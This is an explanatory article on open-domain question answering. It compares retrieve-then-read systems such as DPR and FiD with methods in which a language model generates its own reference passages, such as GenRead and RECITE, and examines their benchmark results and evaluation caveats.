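# Generating reference passages with a language model instead of retrieving them

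## Answering from memory or from documents: question answering before September 2022

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject when no document comes with the question. Usually, one program searches a large collection such as Wikipedia for relevant passages, and another extracts or writes the answer from them. Chen and colleagues set this two-stage pattern in 2017 with a system named DrQA. Around 2019, researchers began to take seriously the idea of getting answers from large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict words from huge amounts of text. These models retain many facts from that text in their weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. A system can therefore have a model answer from memory, or have it write a background passage from memory and then answer from that passage as if it came from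 an encyclopedia.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. A retriever finds existing passages for a question, while a generator is a language model that writes a new passage. The reader takes the question and the passages and gives the answer. One model can serve as both generator and reader.

### Four routes to an answer

The question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" comes from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of real Google searches. A system can reach the answer, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, in four ways.

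In closed-book answering, the model receives only the question and returns the name its weights make most likely, whether that is Röntgen's or another. The output doesn't show where the name came from. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the task after closed-book exams, for which students must memorise the material beforehand.

A retrieve-then-read pipeline first searches a collection of documents. The retriever might return a paragraph from the Wikipedia article on Röntgen, one from a list of laureates and several about other physicists. The reader gets these passages and the question, and picks out the name. The answer depends on the collection and the search, but a person can open the page to check it, and an editor can correct the page without retraining any model.

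Generate-then-read keeps the reader but replaces the search with a language model, which is instructed to write a background document for the question. The reader then answers from this generated passage. *Generate Rather Than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the GenRead method, includes the sentence that OpenAI's InstructGPT model wrote for the Nobel question. The sentence gives the year 1901, Röntgen's full name and the discovery of the rays later named after him, and the reader answered correctly. The model wrote the passage without any outside source, so it could have given a wrong name just as fluently.

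Hybrid systems use both generated and retrieved text. The simplest kind gives both to the reader model, which in this example would receive InstructGPT's sentence and the Wikipedia paragraphs. Another kind adds generated text to the search query to give the retriever more to match, and passes only the search results to the reader model.

### Finding and reading passages

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, treats each passage as a bag of words, ignoring their order. It gives a high score to passages that contain the question's words, especially words that are rare in the collection. For the Nobel question, "Nobel" and "physics" count for far more than "who". BM25 needs no training, but it fails when the question and passage use different vocabulary. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about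 the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose answer is in a passage about the "villain" Sauron.

Their own retriever, DPR, compares learned vectors. Two separate networks, both built on the language model BERT, turn the question and the passage into lists of 768 numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two lists:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q is the question encoder and E_P is the passage encoder. In training, the encoders learn to score a question's own passage higher than passages paired with other questions, and higher than a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. Because a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the system can compute the vectors for all of Wikipedia (21 million blocks of 100 words) once and search them for each question. DPR's top 20 passages included one with the answer for 78.4% of NQ questions, compared with 59.1%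 for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, a dataset whose annotators wrote each question while looking at the source paragraph and so reused its words.

Even with better search, the reader model still has to combine many passages. A standard transformer, the type of network behind all these models, compares every word of its input with every other, so the computation for one long input grows with the square of its length. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, avoided this with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which attaches the question to each passage and encodes each pair separately. The decoder, the part of the network that writes the answer, then draws on all the encoded passages at once. Computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of passages, and the model can read 100 of them. Going from 10 passages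 to 100 added 3.5 points of accuracy on NQ and 6 on a set of quiz questions. FiD works the same way wherever its passages come from, so GenRead could later use it on generated ones.

### Datasets and measures

Much of the early evidence on generated passages rests on three datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Source of the accepted answers | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Google searches | Spans that annotators marked in Wikipedia | 3,610 |
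| TriviaQA | Trivia and quiz-league websites | The websites, plus alternative names | 11,313 |
| WebQuestions (WebQ) | Google's search suggestions | Entries in Freebase, a database of facts | 2,032 |

The answers are short enough for a script to mark. The open-domain version of NQ drops any answer longer than five tokens (the words or word pieces that a model handles). Exact match (EM) is the share of a model's answers that are identical to an accepted answer after the script lowercases both and removes articles, punctuation and extra spaces.

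EM penalizes correct answers that a model words differently from the accepted ones. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 NQ answers from their closed-book model that EM had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Twenty differed from the accepted answer only in phrasing, such as "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" for "Kate Mulgrew". For another 20, the dataset was missing a correct answer, and 17 questions had no definite answer without a date or other context. Correcting for these cases raised the model's accuracy to 57.8%, from an EM in the mid-thirties. The problem affects retrieval systems less, since a reader that copies from Wikipedia tends to copy the annotators' wording as well. It is also smaller on TriviaQA, which lists about 14 accepted answers per question, counting aliases, while NQ lists fewer than two.

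Recall@k measures the passages rather than the answer. It is the share of questions for which at least one of k passages contains an accepted answer string. DPR's 78.4% is a recall@20. If a reader can only copy its answer from one of the k passages, its accuracy cannot exceed recall@k.

However, recall@k only checks whether a passage contains an answer string, so a passage can count as a hit without being useful. Yu and colleagues give the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", with Olympia as an accepted answer. DPR's top passage mentions that the ancient Olympic Games took place at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia. It counts as a hit but doesn't state that Zeus was the city's patron. A generated passage may also contain the string in a false statement. For example, a passage claiming that Röntgen won the *second* physics prize would count as a hit for the Nobel question. High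 recall@k is therefore not evidence that a generator's passages are true.

### Language models as stores of facts

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, measured how many facts a language model could supply with no extra training. They turned facts from Wikidata and other sources into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked which word the model ranked first out of about 21,000. Over 41 Wikidata relations, the larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, got 32.3% right on average. A conventional fact-extraction system scored 33.8% when given sentences known to state the facts. BERT scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as capitals and countries, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations. Its wrong answers were usually of the right type. For example, it ranked Rome slightly above the correct answer, Florence,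 as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti.

On 305 SQuAD questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank statements, BERT scored 17.4%, compared with 37.5% for DrQA, which used search. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without understanding the sentences that state the facts. Their test allowed only single-token answers. BERT wrote no sentences, and no system used its output to answer other questions.

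Roberts and colleagues moved on to real questions and free-form answers. They fine-tuned Google's T5 model on pairs of questions and answers, without passages, at sizes from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. EM on TriviaQA rose with size from 23.8 to 42.3, and reached 51.0 after further training on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out. Karpukhin and colleagues reported 57.9 for a system with retrieval. On NQ the same T5 model scored 34.8, while DPR with its reader scored 41.5. Izacard and Grave later reported that a FiD reader with only 770 million parameters, supplied with passages by plain BM25, scored 44.1 on NQ, well above the closed-book model with 11 billion.

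Some of the closed-book score came from test questions that resembled training questions. Roughly 30% of the test questions in such datasets have a near-duplicate in the training set. Mao, He and colleagues (2020) report NQ scores with and without this overlap in *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. A closed-book version of BART, another language model, scored 67.6 on questions with a near-duplicate and 0.8 on those that shared neither question nor answer with the training set. RAG, a system with retrieval, scored 24.8 on the second group. BART is much smaller than the largest T5, so 0.8 probably understates how well closed-book models answer such questions in general, but the drop is still hard to dismiss.

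*Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li, later found in controlled experiments that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Having this capacity does not mean a model has learned those facts, however. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a separate estimate, by Lu and colleagues, that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

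Roberts and colleagues had already described practical problems with storing facts in a model's weights. Their model gave realistic-looking answers when it was uncertain, a failure now known as hallucination, and they had no way to update or delete a particular fact. The model also produced only the short answer.

### Writing something before answering

Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, had a model write background text and then used that text to choose an answer. Their tasks were multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, for instance which of two graduates, Brett and Ian, took longer to find a job when one of them had done an internship. The method has three steps:

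1. The generator receives the situation and the opening of a question, such as "What is the purpose of", and completes it ("the internship?").
2. It then completes a matching answer, up to ten tokens long, for example that the purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs. Shwartz and colleagues call this a clarification, and the generator writes many of them.
3. A language model scores each answer choice together with each clarification by how probable the combined text is. The choice with the best single score wins.

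None of this needs training. Self-talk outperformed the same kind of model without clarifications on four of six benchmarks. For example, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.5% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. On CommonsenseQA, however, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.9%.

Shwartz and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate clarifications that had turned a wrong prediction into a right one, including some from sources other than language models. The workers found only about 40% of the intelligible ones helpful and judged many factually wrong. Some unhelpful text may have worked just by adding related words that made the right choice more probable. An improvement in accuracy was therefore poor evidence that the generated text was sound. The clarifications were also fragments, and the method needed a list of choices to score.

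Mao and colleagues did turn to factual questions, but used the generated text only for searching. Their method, generation-augmented retrieval (GAR), trains BART to write a likely answer to a question, a sentence that might contain the answer, and the title of a relevant Wikipedia page. It adds each of these to the question for a separate BM25 search, then takes equal numbers of passages from the three sets of results. On NQ this raised BM25's recall@20 from 62.9% to 74.4%, compared with 80.1% for DPR. At 100 passages, GAR was less than a percentage point behind DPR. With an extractive reader, GAR scored an EM of 41.8, about the same as DPR, and combining the two retrievers gave 43.8.

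A false guess does limited damage in this design because the reader receives only the Wikipedia text that the search returns, not what BART wrote. When asked for the name of Wonder Woman's mother, BART wrote "Mother Magda" (the accepted answer is Queen Hippolyta), but one of the titles it proposed was "Wonder Woman", a sensible place to look. The reader doesn't receive BART's true statements either, so that information is lost if the search doesn't find it.

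*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (2021), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, came closest to generate-then-read. A person writes a few examples that pair a question with useful knowledge. The generator imitates them for a new question, and the answering model receives the resulting statements as extra input, with no fine-tuning. The method set new records on three commonsense tasks. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) illustrates the idea with a question about whether a tank or a car is more likely to fit through an infinitely wide entrance. Models mostly overlooked the entrance's height when asked directly, but took it into account when they wrote down relevant knowledge first.

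Liu and colleagues' method still needed hand-written examples for each task, and it produced short statements about how the world generally works. The questions in NQ, TriviaQA and WebQ mostly ask for a particular name, place or date, which a model cannot work out from general knowledge if that fact is not stored in its weights. GenRead tested whole generated passages on these questions in September 2022.

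## How GenRead and recitation work (2022)

GenRead needs only a large language model and two prompts. In its simplest form, which uses no training data, Yu and colleagues had one model, the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, act as both generator and reader:

1. **Generate.** The first prompt asks the model to write a background document from Wikipedia that would answer the question, followed by the question itself. InstructGPT cannot look at Wikipedia, so naming it only steers the model towards encyclopedic text.
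2. **Read.** The second prompt contains the new passage and the question. It tells the model to answer from the passage with just one entity, such as a person or a place.

The model keeps nothing from the first step except the text of the passage.

The wording of the first prompt matters somewhat. Yu and colleagues asked 30 computer science students to write their own versions and tested them on 200 questions. With the best prompt, 66% of the passages contained an accepted answer. Two prompts that told the model to "retrieve" a document, which it could not do, still reached about 60%.

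### One passage in place of a sum

A closed-book model gives the answer *a* with the highest probability given the question *q*, written p(a | q). GenRead adds a passage *d* between the two:

p(a | q) = Σ_d p(a | d, q) · p(d | q)

Here p(d | q) is the probability that the generator writes passage *d* for question *q*, and p(a | d, q) is the probability that the reader gives answer *a* when given *d* and *q*. The sum covers every passage the generator could write, weighting each by how likely the generator is to write it.

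This sum is infeasible to compute because there are too many possible passages, even at a typical length of 55 tokens. GenRead therefore keeps only one term. It generates one passage by greedy decoding, taking the most probable next token at every step, and uses the reader's answer from that passage as the final answer. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable passage, but it is simple and gives the same text on every run.

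This shortcut can produce a wrong answer, as an invented example shows. Suppose that for the question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the model could write only three passages. One names Hendrik Lorentz and has a probability of 0.4, while the other two name Röntgen and have a probability of 0.3 each. If the reader always repeats the name in the passage, summing over all three passages gives Röntgen 0.6 and Lorentz 0.4, but a system that writes only the most likely passage answers Lorentz.

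### Ten passages for a small reader

When a dataset comes with training questions, GenRead can use a reader trained for the task. Fine-tuning InstructGPT would have been too expensive, so Yu and colleagues trained FiD readers with 770 million or 3 billion parameters. InstructGPT still writes the passages, with its weights unchanged. The reader receives ten passages per question and learns to find the answer in them and word it in the dataset's style. InstructGPT must also write passages for the training questions, nearly 800,000 for NQ.

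Training FiD on 100 passages per question took 64 GPUs about a day. With ten passages per question, the smaller reader trains on a single GPU. But Yu and colleagues estimate that generating ten passages with InstructGPT takes about 3,000 times as much computation as one DPR search. DPR also has to encode Wikipedia once, which takes only about as much computation as generating passages for 2,400 questions.

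### Why the passages repeat, and the clustering remedy

A search returns ten different passages from its collection, but a language model given the same prompt ten times draws from the same probabilities each time. To get more varied passages, Yu and colleagues first tried nucleus sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. This varies the wording more than the content, since the most probable facts are the same each time.

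For example, one WebQ question asks what type of music Mozart composed, and the accepted answers include opera, chamber music and ballet. Nine of the ten sampled passages contained "chamber music", and by the authors' count none contained any other accepted answer. The passages were mostly similar lists of genres. (They did mention "operas", but the count missed the plural.)

Using the students' ten best prompts in place of one helped a little. However, it requires people to write prompts, and a good prompt for one model may not suit another. The remedy that worked best varies the examples in the prompt instead:

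1. The generator writes one passage for every training question. A passage found by BM25 would also do.
2. GPT-3 converts each question-passage pair into an embedding, a list of 12,288 numbers. Similar texts get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called K-means sorts the embeddings into K groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of K centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. K is the number of passages wanted, so ten for the FiD reader.
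4. For each group, the system draws five question-passage pairs at random and puts them in a prompt as examples, followed by the new question.
5. The generator writes one passage from each of the K prompts.

The groups need not be related to the new question. For a question about Mozart, the model writes one passage using each group's examples. Different examples are meant to lead the model to different parts of what it has stored. Two of the ten Mozart passages now contained "opera", seven "chamber music" and one "classical music".

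With the 3-billion-parameter reader, clustering raised EM by an average of 2.2 points over nucleus sampling across NQ, TriviaQA and WebQ. Yu and colleagues also tried drawing the five examples from the whole training set, ignoring the clusters. This lowered EM by only about one point on each dataset, so roughly half of the improvement seems to come just from putting varied examples in the prompt.

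More varied passages are not necessarily more accurate. For another WebQ question, about the districts east of the Jordan River, the accepted answers are "Jordan" and "Golan Heights". Nucleus sampling and clustering both produced an identical passage that names the West Bank, which is west of the river. Another passage from clustering placed the West Bank, the Gaza Strip and the Golan Heights all on the east bank, but it counts as a success because it contains "Golan Heights".

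### Reciting a passage from training

In October 2022, a month after GenRead, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented a similar method, RECITE, in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*. RECITE has a model reproduce a passage of the kind it saw in training and then answer from that passage. They compare the model to a student in a closed-book exam who is asked for the tenth decimal of π. The student has probably never read that the tenth decimal is 5, but may well have learned the sequence 3.1415926535 and can recite it and count.

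GenRead's basic version gives the model an instruction without examples, while RECITE shows it a few examples, usually five. Each example consists of a question, a line stating that the answer is in the following Wikipedia passage, and the passage. For NQ, the passages are real paragraphs that the dataset's annotators had marked, and for TriviaQA, the researchers put them together by hand. The model then writes a passage for the new question in the same pattern. A second prompt gives the model this recitation, some examples of questions with short answers, and the question again. None of this changes the model's weights.

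RECITE also uses several passages. The model generates 20 recitations by random sampling and answers the question from each, and RECITE takes the most common answer. Sun and colleagues reason that a fact often appears in several places in the training text. For instance, Wikipedia could mention the opening of the new London Bridge in both its article on the bridge and its article on March 1973, and a recitation of either would lead to the same answer.

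The samples can be uneven. Asked when daylight saving time started in the US, Google's UL2 model generated one recitation about Britain, two that described the practice without giving a date, and one with the correct year, 1918.

For questions that combine facts from two articles, the model recites two passages in a row, so that the second can build on the first. For example, one question in the HotpotQA dataset asks where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The model recited a sentence naming the director, Adriana Trigiani, then one correctly stating that she lives in Greenwich Village. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out reasoning steps before it answers, it answered only "New York City" or "Manhattan".

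Sun and colleagues tested four models, and recitation improved EM in every case:

| Dataset | Method | PaLM (62 billion parameters) | UL2 (20 billion) | OPT (30 billion) | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Direct answer | 25.8 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 31.5 |
| NQ | Recitation | 28.7 | 14.2 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| TriviaQA | Direct answer | 65.4 | 48.7 | 45.9 | 81.8 |
| TriviaQA | Recitation | 65.8 | 53.4 | 49.0 | 83.5 |
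| HotpotQA | Direct answer | 20.5 | 17.0 | 16.7 | 28.3 |
| HotpotQA | Chain of thought | 23.7 | 17.7 | 16.9 | 34.4 |
| HotpotQA | Recitation | 26.5 | 19.0 | 17.8 | 37.1 |

The comparison with direct answers is uneven, however, because the model had one attempt at a direct answer but 20 attempts and a vote with recitation. The vote seems to matter a great deal. On TriviaQA, UL2 answered 45.7% of questions correctly with a single recitation and 48.7% without any, while OPT scored 42.6% and 45.9%. Both models did better with recitation only when the answer was chosen by a vote over many attempts, and Sun and colleagues report no test of direct answers with a similar vote. The comparison on HotpotQA is fairer, since chain-of-thought prompting also had 20 attempts there.

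Voting also loses some correct answers. For about 20% of the TriviaQA questions, at least one of UL2's 20 attempts was right but a wrong answer got more votes. For another 21%, none of the recitations contained an accepted answer.

Recitation did not clearly beat even BM25, a basic search method. On NQ, UL2 scored 16.3 with a single BM25 passage, two points more than with its own 20 recitations. Codex, a much stronger model, scored higher with recitations (35.8) than with BM25 (33.2). Both models did far better when given the paragraph that annotators had marked (41.0 for UL2 and 49.3 for Codex), so the main weakness was in the recited passages.

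### Varying the recitations by their place in Wikipedia

RECITE's passages can also be repetitive. More randomness in sampling makes the recitations more varied but also makes false statements more likely, so Sun and colleagues added randomness only to the choice of where the passage comes from. For each question, the model samples several Wikipedia locations, each made up of an article title, section headings and a paragraph number, such as the second paragraph under "Enforcement" in the article on child support. The system removes duplicate locations. The model then writes the passage for each remaining location by greedy decoding and reads all the passages together.

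These addresses usually aren't in models' training data, so this version needs fine-tuning. The researchers took paragraphs from Wikipedia pages that Google had returned for users' queries, and used a language model to write a question for each paragraph. They then trained PaLM to produce the address and the paragraph from the question, which took about a day on 64 of Google's TPU chips. PaLM's EM on NQ rose from 28.7 with ordinary recitation to 32.2. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, since it repeated text from pages that people find when they search for answers.

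To get varied passages, GenRead changes the examples in the prompt and lets the model write any background text, while RECITE directs the model toward particular existing paragraphs. GenRead trains a separate reader to take in ten passages at once. The basic version of RECITE has the same model answer from each passage separately, then picks the most common answer.

### What a vote approximates

A third method from the same autumn connects voting to GenRead's formula. Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, had a model with 530 billion parameters write several passages for each question, answer from each one separately, and vote. They present the vote as an approximation of the sum over all passages, which GenRead had reduced to one term. The share of votes for an answer *a* is

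(1/k) · Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

where k is the number of passages, a_i is the answer from passage i, and the bracketed term is 1 if that answer equals *a* and 0 otherwise. Because the model samples its passages, likely ones turn up more often. With enough samples, the share of votes for *a* approaches the total probability of all the passages that lead the reader to *a*. In the invented Nobel example, Röntgen would get about 60% of the votes and win.

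This still differs slightly from the sum because each passage's whole vote goes to the reader's top answer, even when another answer was almost as probable. Voting also doesn't help if most of the likely passages contain the same mistake.

With eight passages per question, the method raised EM from 23.0 to 42.0 on NQ and from 55.3 to 68.6 on TriviaQA, compared with ordinary prompting of the same model. These gains are much larger than RECITE's, but the prompts may explain some of the difference. For each new question, the system uses DPR to find the ten most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their Wikipedia passages. Test and training questions overlap, so an example may contain the answer the model is supposed to recall. Su and colleagues stress that the passages serve as examples, not as a source of knowledge. Yet even a model with 357 million parameters gained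 19 points on NQ, which seems like a lot to attribute to facts stored in such a small model.

### Why a passage with no new information could help

In the basic versions of GenRead and RECITE, the same model writes the passage and reads it. The passage therefore cannot supply a fact that the model's weights lack, apart from anything in the prompt's few examples. In GenRead's case there are no examples, and the question, the instruction and the weights completely determine the passage. InstructGPT nevertheless answered more questions correctly with its own passage than without one on NQ, TriviaQA and WebQ. If the passage adds no information, the gain must come from better access to information that the model already had. (This doesn't apply to the FiD readers. A reader with 770 million parameters can learn plenty from passages by a model more than 200 times its size.)

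Both groups attribute the gain to how language models learn. Little pre-training text consists of a question followed by a bare answer. Yu and colleagues argue that writing a document makes better use of a model's stored knowledge because it is much closer to the pre-training task. Sun and colleagues make the same argument with their π example. They also cite Carlini and colleagues, who found that models reproduce more of their training text when the prompt contains more of the surrounding text. The opening sentences of a generated passage could similarly provide context that makes the needed fact easier to recall.

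The explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it in isolation. Writing a passage also gives the model more computation before it answers, because it runs the whole network again for each new token, and this might help regardless of what the passage contains. In RECITE, about a quarter of UL2's correct answers on TriviaQA followed a recitation that did not contain the answer. In those cases the model must have got the answer from its weights, with or without help from the passage.

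At least two of GenRead's three reading prompts ask for "just one entity", while its closed-book prompts don't. Short answers do better on EM, so this instruction alone could raise the score. It probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since InstructGPT scored lower with BM25 passages than with no passage, even though the reading prompts were the same. But irrelevant passages can also lower the score, which could hide any benefit from the instruction.

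A cleaner experiment would replace the passage with meaningless text of equal length and keep the prompt and the number of attempts the same. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues ran controlled tests of this kind on reasoning models and found that both the extra computation and the recalled facts help.

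## How GenRead's passages scored against retrieved ones (2022)

Yu and colleagues compared generated and retrieved passages in two settings. In the zero-shot setting, InstructGPT answered each question from a single passage, without seeing any examples from the datasets. In the supervised setting, a FiD reader trained on each dataset read ten passages. In both settings, generated passages did better than those from DPR or Google on TriviaQA and WebQ, but worse than DPR's on NQ.

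### One passage, read by InstructGPT

The zero-shot test used the same reader and prompts throughout and varied only the source of the passage. One source was Contriever, a dense retriever trained without labelled questions.

| Source of the passage | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| BM25 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| Contriever | 18.0 | 51.3 | 16.6 |
| DPR | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
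| Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| GenRead | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

GenRead improved EM over using no passage by 7.1 points on NQ, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 6.0 on WebQ, an average of 4.9. The paper's text gives the average gain as 6.9, which doesn't match these scores or a slightly different set in its appendix, where the average gain is 5.2.

GenRead's lead over Google on TriviaQA is too small to mean much. Yu and colleagues tried three wordings of the reading prompt and averaged the results. Depending on the wording, Google's score on TriviaQA ranged from 57.5 to 60.3 and GenRead's from 58.5 to 59.3. But on WebQ, GenRead was ahead with all three wordings.

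DPR had an advantage in this comparison because its training included questions from these datasets. BM25 and Contriever had no such training, and GenRead beat them on NQ by 8 and 10 points. But reading only one passage puts any retriever at a disadvantage. DPR's top passage contained an accepted answer for only 53.2% of TriviaQA questions, while InstructGPT could answer 57.5% without a passage. Passages from BM25, Contriever and DPR all lowered InstructGPT's TriviaQA score, so unhelpful passages evidently made it miss some questions it could otherwise answer.

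GenRead's gain over using no passage may partly reflect how the answers were worded. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues checked by hand the answers 12 systems gave to 301 NQ questions. Without passages, a later version of InstructGPT had an EM of 12.6 when it received only the question and 33.9 when the prompt also contained 64 example questions with short answers. Human judges marked 71.4% of its answers correct in the first case and 75.8% in the second, so most of the 21-point difference in EM came from wording. Some of GenRead's 7.1-point gain on NQ could likewise come from its reading prompts, which asked for a single entity. This doesn't affect comparisons between sources of passages, because the same reading prompts were used for all of them.

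### Ten passages, read by a trained reader

In the supervised test, a FiD reader with 3 billion parameters learned to answer from ten passages per question.

| Source of the passages | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 50.1 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
| Google search | 45.0 | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| GenRead, nucleus sampling | 42.6 | 69.6 | 52.6 |
| GenRead, clustering | 45.6 | 71.6 | 54.4 |
| DPR and GenRead merged | 54.0 | 74.3 | 56.2 |

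With clustering, GenRead beat DPR by 5.3 points on TriviaQA and 3.6 on WebQ, but lost by 4.5 on NQ. The pattern was the same with a 770-million-parameter reader. On TriviaQA, this smaller reader scored 70.2 with generated passages, more than the larger reader, four times its size, scored with DPR's passages.

Results on other tasks were closer. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a trained reader judged 89.6% of claims correctly with generated passages, compared with 90.2% for a FiD system with retrieval. On FM2, whose claims come from players trying to fool each other, the scores were 77.8% with generated passages and 77.6% with retrieval. Yu and colleagues suggest that retrieval is easier in fact checking because a full claim gives the retriever more to match than a question does. In a dialogue task, generated passages raised the overlap between the system's replies and human ones (F1) from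 17.5 to 19.1.

### Recall with one passage and with ten

Recall@k helps explain the scores, because it separates the quality of one passage from the variety of a set.

| Source of the passages | NQ, k = 1 | NQ, k = 10 | TriviaQA, k = 1 | TriviaQA, k = 10 | WebQ, k = 1 | WebQ, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 44.6 | 74.5 | 53.2 | 75.3 | 45.4 | 70.5 |
| GenRead, nucleus sampling | 40.1 | 66.2 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 49.5 | 71.4 |
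| GenRead, clustering | 48.0 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 82.9 | 54.5 | 73.3 |

On NQ, a single passage from GenRead's clustering method contained an accepted answer more often than DPR's top passage, but DPR scored higher when each method supplied ten. Going from one passage to ten added 30 points for DPR and only 23 for clustering. On WebQ, GenRead's lead shrank more slowly, from 9.1 points with one passage to 2.8 with ten and 0.2 with twenty. Generated passages tend to repeat one another, so each extra one adds less than an extra retrieved passage does.

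With one passage (k = 1), GenRead beat DPR's recall on NQ only when it used clustering, which adds examples from the training set to the prompt. Clustering's 7.9-point advantage over nucleus sampling must come from these examples, because a single passage cannot benefit from variety. The version of GenRead that needs no training data therefore did not match DPR's recall on NQ, even at k = 1.

Recall@k gives full credit for one accepted answer, even when a question has several. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured answer coverage, the share of all accepted answers that appear in the ten passages. If the passages about Mozart's music mention chamber music but not ballet, they get only partial credit. Clustering covered 61.7% of the accepted answers on NQ, compared with 67.9% for DPR. It covered more than DPR on WebQ (62.1% to 58.8%) and on TriviaQA (76.5% to 67.3%, when alternative names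 don't count separately). In these figures, generated text has lower coverage than retrieved text only on NQ, although Yu and colleagues write that it tends to have lower coverage because it is less varied.

### Are generated passages easier to read?

Finding a passage with the answer is only half the task, since the reader must also pick the answer out. To compare this step alone, Yu and colleagues selected questions for which both the retrieved and the generated passages contained an accepted answer. The FiD reader answered this share of them correctly:

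| Dataset | DPR | GenRead, nucleus sampling | GenRead, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 63.1 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| TriviaQA | 80.2 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| WebQ | 63.3 | 63.8 | 66.7 |

The paper's example is the Zeus question, for which DPR's passage mentions Olympia without identifying Zeus as the city's patron god. InstructGPT's passage opens with that fact, in nearly the same words as the question. A model that writes a passage for a particular question can state the answer directly, while encyclopedia writers did not have that question in mind.

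Besides directness, repetition may help explain the difference. For the Zeus question, "Olympia" appeared in one of the ten passages from DPR and nine of the ten from clustering. The test required each set to contain the answer at least once, but did not equalise how often it appeared. Repetition probably makes a correct answer easier for the reader to pick out, even if no single passage is especially clear, but it would do the same for a wrong answer that appears in most of the passages. It also lowers recall, because it leaves less room for other candidates.

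On NQ, passages generated with clustering were also only slightly easier for the reader model than DPR's, by 0.9 points, and passages from nucleus sampling were harder. Ease of reading therefore could not make up for the generated passages' lower recall on NQ.

### Merging both sources

The reader scored higher with both kinds of passage than with either kind alone on all three datasets. Merging them added 3.9 points on NQ, 8.0 on TriviaQA and 5.4 on WebQ over DPR's passages alone, and 8.4, 2.7 and 1.8 points over generated passages alone. Each source therefore supplied answers that the other lacked, even on NQ, where generated passages did worse than DPR's on their own.

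Part of such a gain could come from reading more text. Yu and colleagues checked this with the 770-million-parameter reader by keeping the total number of passages constant and replacing ten of DPR's with generated ones. The mixture still did better than retrieved passages alone, including when the total was much larger than ten.

### Why generation lost on NQ

The paper attributes the loss on NQ mainly to questions whose answers change over time. The dataset's accepted answers match Wikipedia as it stood around December 2018, and DPR searches a copy from that date, while InstructGPT's training data also includes later text. For example, the accepted answer for the number of casinos in Atlantic City is eleven, although the number had since fallen to nine. The system with DPR answered "eleven" and was marked correct, while GenRead answered "nine" and was marked wrong.

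Yu and colleagues list eight such cases, in all of which GenRead gave an answer that they consider correct but NQ does not accept. At least one of these is a mistake. Asked when the US did not go to the Olympics, GenRead answered 1984, the year Los Angeles hosted the Summer Games. (The American boycott was in 1980.)

To show the size of the problem, Yu and colleagues cite Zhang and Choi's estimate in *SituatedQA* (2021) that about 16.5% of NQ questions have answers that depend on context. They describe all of these questions as time-dependent, but the estimate also includes questions whose answers depend on the asker's location.

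*Atlas* (2022), which describes a retrieval-based model of the same name, provides more direct evidence. Atlas scored 64.0 on NQ when it searched Wikipedia from December 2018 and 59.6 when it searched the December 2021 edition. The newer edition lowered the score by 4.4 points, about the same as GenRead's deficit against DPR. Google's passages also fit the explanation, since they beat DPR's on TriviaQA and WebQ but fell 5.1 points short on NQ, as one would expect of a search engine that returns current pages. The evidence that outdated labels put GenRead at a disadvantage is convincing, but none of these figures shows how much of its deficit they caused.

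Incomplete labels also put generated text at a disadvantage because it is less likely to match Wikipedia's exact wording. For the actor who played Lionel in the sitcom *As Time Goes By*, NQ's accepted answer is "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer". The retrieved passage contained that name, but InstructGPT wrote "Geoffrey Palmer", so GenRead's correct answer counted as an error.

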